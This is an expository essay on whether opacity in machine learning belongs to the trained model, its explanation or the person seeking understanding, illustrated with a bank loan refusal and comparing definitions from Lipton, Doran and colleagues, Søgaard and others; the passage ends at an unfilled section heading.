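# Opacity and interpretability: is opacity a property of an algorithm or of its explanation?

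## What is being disputed when an automated decision is called opaque?

In writing on automated decisions, a system or decision is opaque if people cannot see into it or cannot follow it. Opacity became a common complaint as banks, courts, hospitals and employers adopted machine learning, in which a computer fits a decision rule to past examples instead of receiving the rule from a programmer. Writers usually contrast opacity with transparency or interpretability, and researchers in explainable AI build tools to reduce it. But writers disagree about whether the word describes the algorithm, the explanation that people receive, or a relation between a system and whoever is trying to understand it.

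Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application after a scoring program rates it, and she asks why. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine the bank replying that the algorithm gave a "no" to her request. The reply is true and states a reason, since the program's output did lead to the refusal. But they compare it to a parent's "because I said so", because it appeals to authority without telling her how the program reached its answer. Something in this exchange is opaque to her, and it could be any of five things.

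### Five things that can be unclear

Before the bank could score anyone, a developer ran a learning procedure on the records of past borrowers. The procedure adjusted a set of numbers until the resulting scores matched, as closely as possible, who had repaid and who had not. How well people understand this procedure is separate from how well they understand the model it produces. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that for linear models, which multiply each of an applicant's details by a weight and add up the results, one can prove that training will settle on a single solution. No comparable guarantee covers neural networks, which pass the details through many layers of simple weighted units. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this gap in understanding "learning opacity" and stress that a network's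 own designers face it even with full access to the training.

What the procedure leaves behind is the trained model, a function that takes an applicant's details and returns a score. Authors who call "the algorithm" opaque usually mean this function. The habit invites confusion, because the learning procedure is an algorithm too. Even Stein and Raidl, who separate the two with care, open by calling machine learning algorithms opaque on the ground that we do not know the reasons for their predictions, and later use "learning algorithm" for the procedure that adjusts the weights. (Their own name for the trained model is "prediction function".)

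An applicant has good reason to ask about the trained model as well as her own record. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, report a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart across the three major US credit bureaus. They infer that the scoring systems either have very different hidden biases or are highly arbitrary. This inference may be premature, since the bureaus may also hold different records on the same person. Still, the applicant cannot assume that her history alone accounts for her score.

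An applicant could understand her own refusal without understanding the model that produced it. A decision tree, which sorts applicants by a branching series of yes-or-no tests, may have too many branches for anyone to take in, while the path to her refusal runs through four or five tests that anyone could read. Lipton observes that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path from its root to any one leaf.

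The dispute can also be about the explanation the bank gives. A bank with a short, readable scoring formula can still send a letter containing only the word "no". Another bank, whose model none of its staff can follow, can send a letter in plain English that may or may not correctly describe what the model computed.

The last point in dispute is whether the applicant understands what she reads. If the letter cites her debt ratio, a loan officer knows what that means and what would change it, but the applicant may not. Besold and Uckelman hold that nobody can decide for another person whether something is an explanation for them, because that depends on what the person already believes and wants to do. The explanation someone needs also depends on how much time they have. Guidotti and colleagues note that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, whereas a loan procedure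 leaves time for a longer and more exhaustive one.

These five things often appear together in a single sentence. Introducing their review of the philosophical literature, *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) describe some algorithms as black boxes with opaque workings, whose decisions so far cannot be explained or justified. This is harmless as a description of a general worry, but it causes difficulty when someone proposes a remedy, because a remedy for one of the five can leave the others unchanged.

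In a much-cited 2016 list, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) repeats, Jenna Burrell names three causes of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the systems. Any of these could make the loan refusal opaque. If the bank keeps a simple formula as a trade secret, the applicant understands the decision no better than she would if the bank used a neural network, though disclosing the formula would give her most of the help she needs.

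### Two distinctions among explanations

An explanation may cover the whole model or one decision. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable if a person can follow the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for a specific one. The applicant who asks why they were refused wants a local explanation. An inspector who suspects that the bank disfavours certain neighbourhoods needs something closer to a global one, because no single refusal would reveal the pattern.

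Explanations also differ in where they come from. Sometimes a person can read the explanation off the model itself. The US company FICO, whose credit scores many lenders use, trains its credit models by logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of an applicant's details, such as the average age of her accounts, her debt ratio and her number of late payments. Lipton reports that FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this method. With other models, someone has to produce the explanation in a separate step after training, and the literature calls the result post-hoc. A common technique is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one, and explain that instead. The explanation's value then depends on the surrogate's fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues define as how accurately it reproduces the outputs of the black box. Lipton contrasts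 the two kinds of explanation by the questions they address, how the model works and what else we can learn from it. He warns that the distinction is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to find out what a model's internal numbers represent, which also helps explain how it works.

The two distinctions cross, so the bank has four kinds of explanation to choose from.

| | Read off the model | Produced afterwards |
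|---|---|---|
| **Whole model** | The bank publishes the weight that its formula puts on each detail | An analyst fits a small decision tree that imitates a neural network's scores |
| **One decision** | The bank works through the formula for this applicant and shows which details cost her the loan | An analyst fits a simple formula to the network's scores for applications very like hers |

Published classifications do not always cover all four. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) separates explanation "by design" from the explanation of black boxes, then divides only the latter into explanations of the model and explanations of an outcome. The same division applies to a bank with a readable formula, since publishing the formula is different from working through one application. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes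 a more general scheme that sorts kinds of interpretability by the part of machine learning we want to explain and the part we use to explain it. Under such a scheme, explaining the refusal by the applicant's debts differs in kind from explaining it by the past borrowers whose records shaped the model.

"Afterwards" here means after training, not necessarily after the decision. Besold and Uckelman hold that an explanation given before a decision can generally describe only the mechanism, unless the model is so simple and so fully specified that anyone could work out the rationale for a particular decision in advance. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, puts more weight on explanations given before the decision. A person thinking of applying can ask which factors would decide the outcome, and that may well be the more useful thing to know for someone planning her finances.

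### Three accounts of where the opacity lies

The algorithm view makes opacity an attribute of the trained model itself. If the bank's scoring function is too large or too tangled to follow, it is opaque, whoever asks about it and whatever letter the bank sends. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, call this the "received view" among researchers in explainable AI. As they describe it, opacity is intrinsic to machine learning systems because these systems are complex and store what they have learned as numbers instead of as rules and symbols. Facchini and Termine reject the view, and they say that most of its adherents hold it only implicitly, so attributing it to particular researchers requires care. They quote the survey by Guidotti and colleagues as an example. That survey lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised interpretable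 kinds, but it also defines interpretability by what a human can understand and treats the user's expertise as relevant.

On the explanation view, a decision is opaque when no explanation of it is available that its recipient can understand. Vaassen defines opacity more precisely, for systems rather than single decisions. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is "not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes". In his sense, a factor helps to causally explain an outcome if the outcome, or its probability, changes when that factor is changed and the other causes are left alone. So the applicant would have an explanation if she learned that smaller debts, with everything else in her application unchanged, would have got her the loan. She would not need to know how the program represents debt, and the code might contain no explicit rule about it.

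The relational view holds that a system is opaque only to someone, and only with respect to some question. Facchini and Termine take this view, holding that the meaning of "opaque" varies with a person's purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. The bank's analyst may rightly find the model clear enough to check that high scores go with repayment. The applicant can't work out from the same model what to change before she applies again, so she is also right to call it opaque.

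### What turns on the choice

The views lead to different remedies. Someone who thinks opacity is a property of the trained model will want the bank to use a different model, perhaps a short formula instead of a neural network. If opacity is a property of the explanation, the bank can keep its network and explain it better. If opacity is relative to a person and a question, one explanation will not be enough, because what helps the applicant plan her next application may be useless to an inspector looking for discrimination. Legal duties to explain decisions raise the same choice, since a rule could apply to the model or to the notice the applicant receives.

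A view of what opacity is does not fully determine the remedy. A bank could accept Vaassen's definition and still simplify its model, if that is the easiest way to give applicants a causal explanation they can grasp. The choice of remedy still matters because replacing a complex model can reduce accuracy, though *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that the loss varies and may often be small. The same paper treats algorithm design and disclosure as separate decisions, each with its own tradeoffs, and adds that restraining a self-serving decision-maker does not always require a detailed understanding of the algorithm. A bank that confuses the two decisions might waste effort replacing its network with a readable formula while still sending rejection letters that give no reasons.

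Most of the dispute lies in differing definitions, which are seldom debated directly. Facchini and Termine are unusual in naming a view and arguing against it. More often, an author adopts a definition and works from it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) defines opacity as a lack of interpretability, but concedes that this does not cover the whole phenomenon. The definition could not settle much anyway, because "interpretability" also has competing definitions. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025) likewise finds no consensus on what providing an explanation should mean when machine learning supports a decision. Philosophers have drawn finer distinctions, such as Florian Boge's between how a network learns and what it learns, and Anders Søgaard's between why a network gives a certain output and why its internal numbers came out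 as they did. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* lists these distinctions as related but not equivalent.

Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, starts from what working scientists and commentators say when they complain of opacity. He finds that they describe difficulties in achieving particular things, such as predicting a model's outputs accurately, and that these difficulties have several partial causes. "Opacity" can then be either an umbrella term for all the difficulties or the name of the one problem that does most to explain them. In the first sense, the three views hardly compete, since the bank's model, its letter and the applicant's understanding of the letter can each be a source of trouble. They compete only if the word must refer to the source that matters most. No definition can settle which one that is, because it depends on facts such as whether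 a simpler model or a clearer letter would enable the applicant to predict the bank's answer to a changed application.

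## Is opacity the opposite of interpretability?

Many people use "opaque" to mean "not interpretable". If the two words are opposites, a bank that scores applicants with an opaque network cannot call its model interpretable, however well its letters to applicants explain its decisions. If they aren't, the bank may be able to keep the network and still meet a demand for interpretability.

Opacity and interpretability could be opposites in more than one sense. Every whole number is either odd or even, and none is both. "Hot" and "cold" are ends of a scale, so making a room hotter makes it less cold. Other pairs, such as "cheap" and "durable", only look like opposites because they seldom occur together. If even one model is both opaque and interpretable, or neither, the two qualities are not opposites in the way odd and even are. If one model is both more opaque and more interpretable than another,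 the qualities are not ends of a scale. They are fully independent only if all four combinations are possible.

### Transparency as the opposite

Lipton, whose 2016 paper supplied much of the vocabulary that later authors use, informally describes opacity as the opposite of transparency, which he takes to mean some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. He uses "interpretability" more broadly. A model can be interpretable if it is transparent or if someone can explain its outputs after the fact.

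He distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. The third level, algorithmic transparency, is a property of the training procedure. His example is linear models, for which training provably leads to a single solution.

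Lipton warns against accepting decomposability blindly. In a linear model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who finds such a weight intuitive may be reading meaning into the analyst's choice of inputs.

A model can do well on one level and badly on another. Lipton observes that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. A full tree twenty tests deep has more than a million endpoints, while a network with ten inputs, one layer of five hidden units and a single output has only 61 adjustable numbers. The network is therefore easier to survey as a whole. But the tree is easier to use for working out one applicant's result by hand, because it takes twenty yes-or-no tests and the network takes 55 multiplications. The tree's tests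 can also have plain meanings, while the hidden units may have none. Lipton accordingly suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the work each prediction requires.

He concludes that no family of models is interpretable merely because it is linear, rule-based or tree-shaped. Choosing between a linear model and a deep one often means trading one level of transparency for another. The linear model may need heavily engineered inputs to match the deep network's accuracy, and it then keeps its algorithmic transparency but loses decomposability. So even opacity and transparency do not form a single scale unless one first picks a level.

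Lipton states that people can interpret opaque models after the fact without giving up accuracy. He compares these models to human decision-makers. Nobody can simulate a colleague's brain, and she may decide by one process and explain by another, yet people call her decisions interpretable because she can give reasons for them. Lipton warns that such reasons can mislead. Journalists and social scientists have shown that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and a developer who tunes a system to give pleasing explanations could make it mislead people in the same way.

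Suppose we fix a level and treat transparency as a yes-or-no matter. Under Lipton's definitions, a transparent model is thereby interpretable, so no model can be both transparent and uninterpretable, but the other three combinations are possible. This makes "opaque" and "interpretable" what logicians call subcontraries: both can be true of a model, but they cannot both be false of it. "Some of the guests came" and "some of the guests stayed away" are related in the same way. People who use "opaque" and "interpretable" as antonyms assume that the two can never both be true, but Lipton's definitions support only the weaker claim that an uninterpretable model must be opaque.

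### A black box that emits words

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, took up Lipton's complaint that researchers use "interpretability" without an agreed meaning. They searched a decade of conference proceedings in language processing, neural computation, computer vision and cognitive science for words containing "explain", "interpret" or "compreh", and examined the surrounding words. Authors sometimes used the terms for probing a system's mechanism, and sometimes for relating an explanation to particular inputs. Doran, Schulz and Besold acknowledge that the search was shallow, and it serves more as motivation for their classification than as evidence for it.

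"What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?" (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) calls a system opaque if the user cannot see the mechanism that maps inputs to outputs. In an interpretable system, the user can see the mapping and study and understand it mathematically, for instance by comparing the weights in a regression. A comprehensible system produces symbols, usually words or images, along with its output, and the user works out from them how the input relates to the output. The easier this is for the user, the more comprehensible the system is.

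A comprehensible system may still be a black box. Doran and colleagues compare it to a doctor who tells a patient which test results point to the diagnosis, but not how the tests work. She can also outline the technical route from symptoms to diagnosis for another doctor, in which case she resembles an interpretable model. On these definitions, a system can be both opaque and comprehensible, but not both opaque and interpretable, because interpretation requires a visible mechanism.

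The classification leaves unclear whether a comprehensible system can also be opaque. Doran and colleagues also describe an opaque system as an oracle that gives no indication of how or why it makes its predictions, but a system that emits helpful words gives some indication. A comprehensible system can stay opaque only if "opaque" refers to the mechanism alone. Doran and colleagues also count secrecy as a source of opacity, alongside systems whose code would give no insight even if someone inspected it. A bank could therefore make a secret points formula interpretable by publishing it.

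In their view, neither interpretable nor comprehensible systems produce explanations, and they reserve "truly explainable" for a system that reasons from its own symbols and a store of background knowledge to a finished explanation. With the other two kinds of system, the user has to do the reasoning, and users with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently.

### Interpretable by itself

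Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, come much closer to treating opacity as the opposite of interpretability. Like Lipton, they oppose transparency to being a black box, but they also treat transparency as another name for interpretability. They describe interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active and covers the steps taken to clarify a model's workings. They call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, and they say that interpretability comes from a model's design. It follows that an opaque model is not interpretable and that no explanation added later can make it so.

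They do not apply this either-or consistently. Their glossary also defines interpretability as the ability to explain something or give its meaning in understandable terms, which an added explanation might well do, and they later describe post-hoc techniques as enhancing the interpretability of models that are not interpretable by design. They also treat explanation as relative to an audience. Logistic regression counts as transparent, yet a lay audience may need a visualisation to follow it. The either-or therefore holds only for a given reader, and only if we decide how much understanding is enough.

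Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nest Lipton's levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. This is wrong on Lipton's definitions. A person could work through a short formula whose inputs are labelled only "feature 1" to "feature 6" without knowing what they mean, and could simulate the 61-number network even though its training isn't guaranteed to reach a single solution. The nesting is easier to defend on their own definitions, since they apply algorithmic transparency partly to the way a model gets from input to output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) still departs from Lipton in this way, citing him for the three dimensions but defining algorithmic transparency as the openness of the process from input to output. It follows him on size, limiting the depth of its decision trees to keep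 them simulatable.

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, agree that a transparent model is one that is interpretable by itself, but they define interpretability as a property of an explanation. An explanation is interpretable if it is compact and gives a single rationale that is similar for similar cases. It has fidelity if it is true to the model and contains enough information to compute the output for a given input. An AI system is explainable if its model is interpretable, in which case the model serves as its own explanation, or if it comes with a separate explanation that is interpretable and has fidelity.

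They see no practical need for Doran and colleagues' distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems. They reason that if nobody can access a model's inner workings, this limits how accurately an explanation can describe the model, and fidelity already measures that accuracy. This may be enough for a hospital comparing two tools. It is less useful to someone looking for a remedy, because a low fidelity score doesn't show whether the explanation falls short because the vendor withheld the model or because nobody could have understood the model anyway.

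Their definition also makes it hard to call the two words opposites. Opposites must apply to the same thing, but on this account opacity belongs to the model and interpretability belongs to the explanation. A model can therefore be opaque even if a letter explaining it is readable. The words can conflict only when the model is supposed to serve as its own explanation.

### An attempt at a common vocabulary

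*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz et al., 2022) tries to unify the growing number of definitions across disciplines. It tabulates the definitions in earlier machine-learning papers and shows that researchers disagreed about most of the main terms. Some treated "interpretable" and "explainable" as equivalent, but more distinguished them. To go beyond computer science, the group invited 18 experts to an online round table on 29 April 2021, as part of an EU-funded project, with seven short talks and a panel discussion. The taxonomy draws on eight fields: law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI, sociology, labour rights and healthcare research. The organisers chose the experts for their publications, interest and availability, and say they did not steer the discussion towards agreement.

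Under the group's shared definition, an AI system is interpretable if people can translate its working principles and outcomes into human-understandable language without affecting the system's validity. The definition is modeled on mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another so that every theorem stays valid. Few explanations of a neural network meet that standard, so Graziani and colleagues relax it to allow approximations that preserve as much validity as possible. This leaves open how rough an approximation can be before the system stops being interpretable.

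The group's view of opacity is close to Lipton's. It defines a transparent system as one with a "non-opaque" process for generating outputs, meaning that the parts have known roles and a human user can simulate the process. Interpretability is broader and includes post-hoc explanation. The group did not resolve the disagreement between disciplines over transparency. Lawyers treat it as subjective, dependent on what the recipient knows and understands, while technical researchers treat it as an objective property of the system. For example, an engineer asked how transparent a car is would think of its pistons, while a legislator would think of whether the driver has been told how to start, stop and steer it. The group recommends a main definition for each term but says it does not mean to impose one taxonomy above another.

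### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Later authors still disagree about the terms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some separate interpretability from explainability and others use them interchangeably. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, mistakenly told teachers that Lipton treats explainability as the overarching term, with transparency and interpretability beneath it. In notes added after publication, they corrected the overarching term to interpretability and acknowledged that they had presented another paper's definition of interpretability as one of explainability.

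Some researchers still treat opacity as nearly the opposite of interpretability. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define a black box as a non-interpretable model whose decision process is opaque to stakeholders, and interpretable AI as a transparent "glass box". They conclude that if a second model explained a black box with complete faithfulness, down to its mechanisms and variables, the explained model would no longer be a black box. Any explanation of a black box must therefore be unfaithful, or at least of unknown faithfulness. This follows from their definitions and is not a discovery about explanation methods. Their definitions also imply that a model can stop being a black box because of what researchers find out about it. They accept this when they call black boxes "temporarily or persistently" non-interpretable.

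Other authors treat opacity and interpretability as matters of degree. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* reports a common view that some black boxes are more opaque than others. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* rates neural networks one out of five for interpretability, decision trees four, and linear regression five. Such scores may be a fair guide to typical cases, but a single score for all decision trees can't reflect the difference between a tree with four tests and one with a million endpoints.

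A third usage defines opacity by disclosure. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) call a language model transparent if its maker releases the architecture and parameters, and opaque if the maker keeps them closed. They define interpretability separately, as how far people can directly understand a model's internals, and say that language models with so many parameters are not inherently interpretable. A released model can therefore be transparent and uninterpretable, a combination that Lipton's definitions exclude. Oddly, they cite Graziani and colleagues for the growing separation of interpretability from explainability but limit interpretability to direct understanding, although the shared definition in Graziani and colleagues' taxonomy includes post-hoc explanation.

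Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, likewise equate transparency with documentation sufficient to scrutinise and govern a system. They say they follow Lipton, though Lipton was writing about understanding the mechanism. Their notion of interpretability is also unusual, because a model can be interpretable through its outputs. A complex network that outlines cell nuclei on a slide counts as interpretable if a pathologist can inspect the outlines without further explanation.

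A model can also be interpretable without being disclosed. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) discusses lenders who use readable if-then rules but do not want competitors to copy them. When a rule refuses an applicant, the lender gives her an explanation made up of conditions she meets. The paper counts this explanation as faithful if it includes every condition in the rule, even if it adds others. For example, if the rule refuses everyone with an income under $5,000, the lender may tell a 20-year-old applicant that it refuses people with an income under $5,000 who are aged 20 or under. This is true, but it does not reveal that the rule also refuses older applicants with the same income. An algorithm chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few other cases as possible.

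Zhong and colleagues defend the definition by pointing out that the lender could have split the rule into one for younger and one for older applicants without changing any decision. But the applicant is still told that her age was a condition when it made no difference, and by Vaassen's causal test it explains nothing. The method shows that disclosure and readability do not always go together, though the explanation she gets is a poor guide to what she should change.

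If transparency means disclosure, opacity and interpretability are independent. A bank can publish a short, interpretable formula or keep it secret, and it can do the same with the weights of a vast network that is hard to interpret.

Some recent papers distinguish kinds of opacity. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) separates structural opacity, which concerns a model's mathematical and computational structure, from semantic opacity, in which the model's steps do not correspond to variables that experts in the field use. A model's computation may be easy to follow but still hard to relate to anything meaningful. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) names causal transparency as the opposite of causal opacity and defines semantic opacity relative to a particular user. On this approach, the opposite of each kind of opacity is a specific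 property rather than interpretability in general.

### One network and one clear letter

The table shows how the main definitions differ. "Well explained" means that someone could explain the system's decisions well while the system stayed opaque.

| Source | Opposed to opacity | What is opaque | Can an opaque system be well explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency | The model, its parts or its training | Yes, after the fact, though the explanation may mislead |
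| Doran and colleagues | Interpretability, which requires transparency | The system's mechanism, as the user sees it | In part: it can be comprehensible, but the user supplies the reasoning |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Transparency, nearly the same as interpretability | The model | Yes, for a given audience |
| Markus and colleagues | Transparency, meaning interpretable by itself | The model | Yes, if the explanation is also faithful |
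| Graziani and colleagues | Transparency | The process that generates outputs | Yes, and the system then counts as interpretable |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Interpretability, equated with transparency | The model's decision process, for a given stakeholder | Not with complete faithfulness, or it would cease to be a black box |
| Hohensinner and colleagues | Transparency, meaning disclosure | The model as its maker releases it | Yes, by a separate process |

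Suppose the bank uses a large, secret neural network to refuse an applicant, and correctly tells her in a letter that she would have got the loan if her debts had been below a third of her income and everything else had stayed the same. The network is still opaque by every definition in the table, but the definitions differ on whether it is interpretable. Lipton would call it interpretable after the fact, and so would Graziani and colleagues if the letter translates enough of what the network did. Doran and colleagues would call it comprehensible but not interpretable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues remark that interpretability comes from design, which implies that the bank has explained the model without making it interpretable.

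Markus and colleagues would find the letter clear, compact and correct. But their definition of fidelity, read strictly, also requires enough information to compute the network's output. One sentence about debts does not provide that, so the system may not yet be explainable. Afroogh and colleagues could accept the sentence as true and still call the network a black box, because the letter leaves nearly all of the network's workings unknown.

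Suppose the letter is just as clear but false, and the network really refused her because of her postcode. The letter then fails Markus and colleagues' test, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also expect an explanation to represent the decision-maker accurately. Doran and colleagues' definition of a comprehensible system does not require this. Lipton's category of post-hoc interpretation includes methods whose explanations, he warns, may not describe the decisions faithfully. So some of these authors would judge the explanation differently because it is false, but none would change their view of whether the network is opaque.

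## Which features of an algorithm could make it opaque in itself?

If a clear letter to the applicant leaves the bank's network as opaque as before, the opacity must come from some feature of the network. Defenders of the algorithm view, which Facchini and Termine call the received view, need to identify that feature. Tran (2026) takes this view in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, a paper on how middle-sized countries can use the opacity of AI to diplomatic advantage, and describes opacity as "intrinsic to the mathematical and representational complexity of these systems".

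The best argument for the view is that opacity remains when its other possible causes are gone. Suppose the bank publishes every weight in its network, and the engineer who built it reads them. Secrecy and technical illiteracy, two of Burrell's three causes, no longer apply, yet the engineer still can't say why the network refused this applicant. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* treats this kind of opacity as affecting all users equally and traces the idea to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations with more relevant steps than a human can follow. The engineer doesn't lack information about the network either. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the weights can write down the whole formula.

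"Complexity" covers many things, however, and some of Tran's candidates are weak. Tran lists randomness as a source of opacity, because many systems draw their outputs from a probability distribution and so give different answers to the same input. But the bank's scoring network always returns the same score for the same input, and it is no easier to understand. Tran also cites models that mistook huskies for wolves because there was snow in the picture. This is odd evidence for intrinsic opacity, since somebody found out that the snow caused the mistake.

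### Two kinds of opacity and a test

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, asked in 2023 which properties of deep networks are sufficient to make them opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data. He compares these two kinds of explanation to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis, either by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier cancer patients.

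Søgaard tests whether a property is sufficient for opacity by adding it to a small model that everyone can understand and checking whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the reverse method, removing a property from a network to see whether it becomes transparent, because opacity may have several sources. Similarly, if a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

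One of his starting models is a decision tree that sorts coloured objects:

```
if the object is red:
    if it is a cylinder, output 1
    otherwise, output 0
otherwise:
    if it is a cylinder, output 0
    otherwise, output 1
```

If every object is red or blue and either a cylinder or a box, the decision tree gives 1 to red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 to red boxes and blue cylinders. Anyone can apply the tree and say why a red box got 0. No weighted sum of colour and shape with a cut-off could give the same results. The two kinds of object that get 1 include one red, one blue, one cylinder and one box, and so do the two that get 0. Both pairs of weighted sums therefore have the same total, so the first pair cannot both be above the cut-off while the second pair are both below it. The tree is therefore nonlinear, which matters for one of Søgaard's verdicts.

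His other starting model is Naive Bayes. It counts how often each feature occurs among past examples of each class, then multiplies the resulting probabilities. If nine in ten past 1s were boxes but only half of past 0s were, being a box favours 1 by 0.9 to 0.5. A person can do these calculations by hand and also recompute the 0.9 from the past examples, so a small Naive Bayes model is transparent in both senses.

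### Five candidate properties

Søgaard applies the test to five properties that other authors have blamed for the opacity of deep networks.

| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: calculation with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs that no weighted sum of the inputs can give | No | No |
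| Instrumentality: parameters with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training on small batches, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

Søgaard argues that size can make a model opaque, because a decision may depend on too many parameters at once. He expects many researchers to call a Naive Bayes model with a million parameters transparent nonetheless, because they could go through the parameters one at a time. Such a model might call a 50-word film review positive because it contains four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review positive because it contains eight and four. As reviews get longer, there are too many relevant words to hold in short-term memory, and no one can grasp an explanation of the form "these outweigh those". Size does not cause training-opacity, because each parameter is still a simple count from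 the data.

He says the same of a tree with thousands or millions of nested conditions, but the argument is weaker here. An expert could not say how such a tree behaves in general, which is the test in the definition, but could often still trace the path to any one refusal. In the film reviews, the difficulty comes from the number of words that affect a single decision, and the number of parameters the model stores is a poor guide to how many words do.

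The starting models show that neither continuity nor nonlinearity is sufficient for opacity. Naive Bayes calculates with probabilities, which are continuous, and the tree for coloured objects is nonlinear, yet neither model is opaque. Søgaard adds that the nonlinear units in most networks follow a familiar pattern, like an income tax that applies only above a threshold. He also chains two such rules. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second turns the result, y, into 4y + 3 if y is above 15 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With some care, one can see that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. Longer chains are harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes that to size.

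Instrumentality is the complaint that a network's hidden units don't stand for anything. Søgaard replies that scientists combine variables all the time. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density, yet a small tree with a test on mass would not be opaque. But this example makes networks look easier to interpret than they are, because mass has a name and physicists know what it does. Suppose a small tree tests whether 0.41 times an applicant's age, minus 1.7 times her late payments, plus 0.08 times her years at her address, is greater than 9. She can check the arithmetic, but she may have no idea why that quantity should matter. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* attributes the opacity of networks to this problem, that one cannot, in general, interpret the formula in terms of the thing it is supposed to describe. Søgaard's definition doesn't specify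 whether to "say why" is to give the calculation or to explain its meaning, so it leaves open whether this tree is opaque.

Incrementality affects only training-opacity. Two networks with identical starting weights can be influenced by different examples if they are trained on the same data in different orders. Søgaard argues that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because each parameter may reflect thousands of examples in an order that nobody recorded. The exceptions are procedures such as ID5R, which updates a decision tree one example at a time but arrives at the same tree whatever the order. To show that training history has no bearing on inference-opacity, he imagines a network whose starting weights happen to match exactly those that another network reached after long training. The two networks are identical, so experts must understand their predictions equally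 well.

If continuity is not a source of opacity, replacing a network's weights with zeros and ones will not make it transparent. Reducing the network's size should help, but Søgaard notes that current methods do not reduce it enough, since removing 95% of a million parameters still leaves 50,000.

### Is training opaque or only unrecorded?

The two-parameter network raises a doubt about training-opacity. If experts can't trace its parameters only because nobody kept a log, the opacity comes from missing records, not from the algorithm. Søgaard himself says that the origin of a network's function is accessible with the training history but not without it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) goes further and describes the training procedure as transparent and only the trained model as opaque. Students in a first course on machine learning often have to program that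 procedure themselves.

Stein and Raidl disagree. Besides where the parameters came from, they ask, for example, why training converges quickly or slowly, or what kind of solution it reaches. They treat the weights as a system evolving over time, like those that natural scientists study, and name three properties that make its course hard to understand. First, small differences in the starting weights may grow, much as a ball placed on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side. Second, training involves feedback, since each adjustment depends on weights that earlier adjustments produced. Third, training is sensitive to the data. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so they conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible.

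The two positions are compatible, because a person can know every rule of a process and still be unable to predict its outcome. A log would let the bank replay its training run exactly, but for a million weights and a million batches it would need a trillion entries. Stein and Raidl add a reason to doubt that a short summary could replace the log. Their argument doesn't prove that no such summary exists, since a process can be unpredictable in detail but still follow a regular overall pattern.

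### Measuring interpretability by computational work

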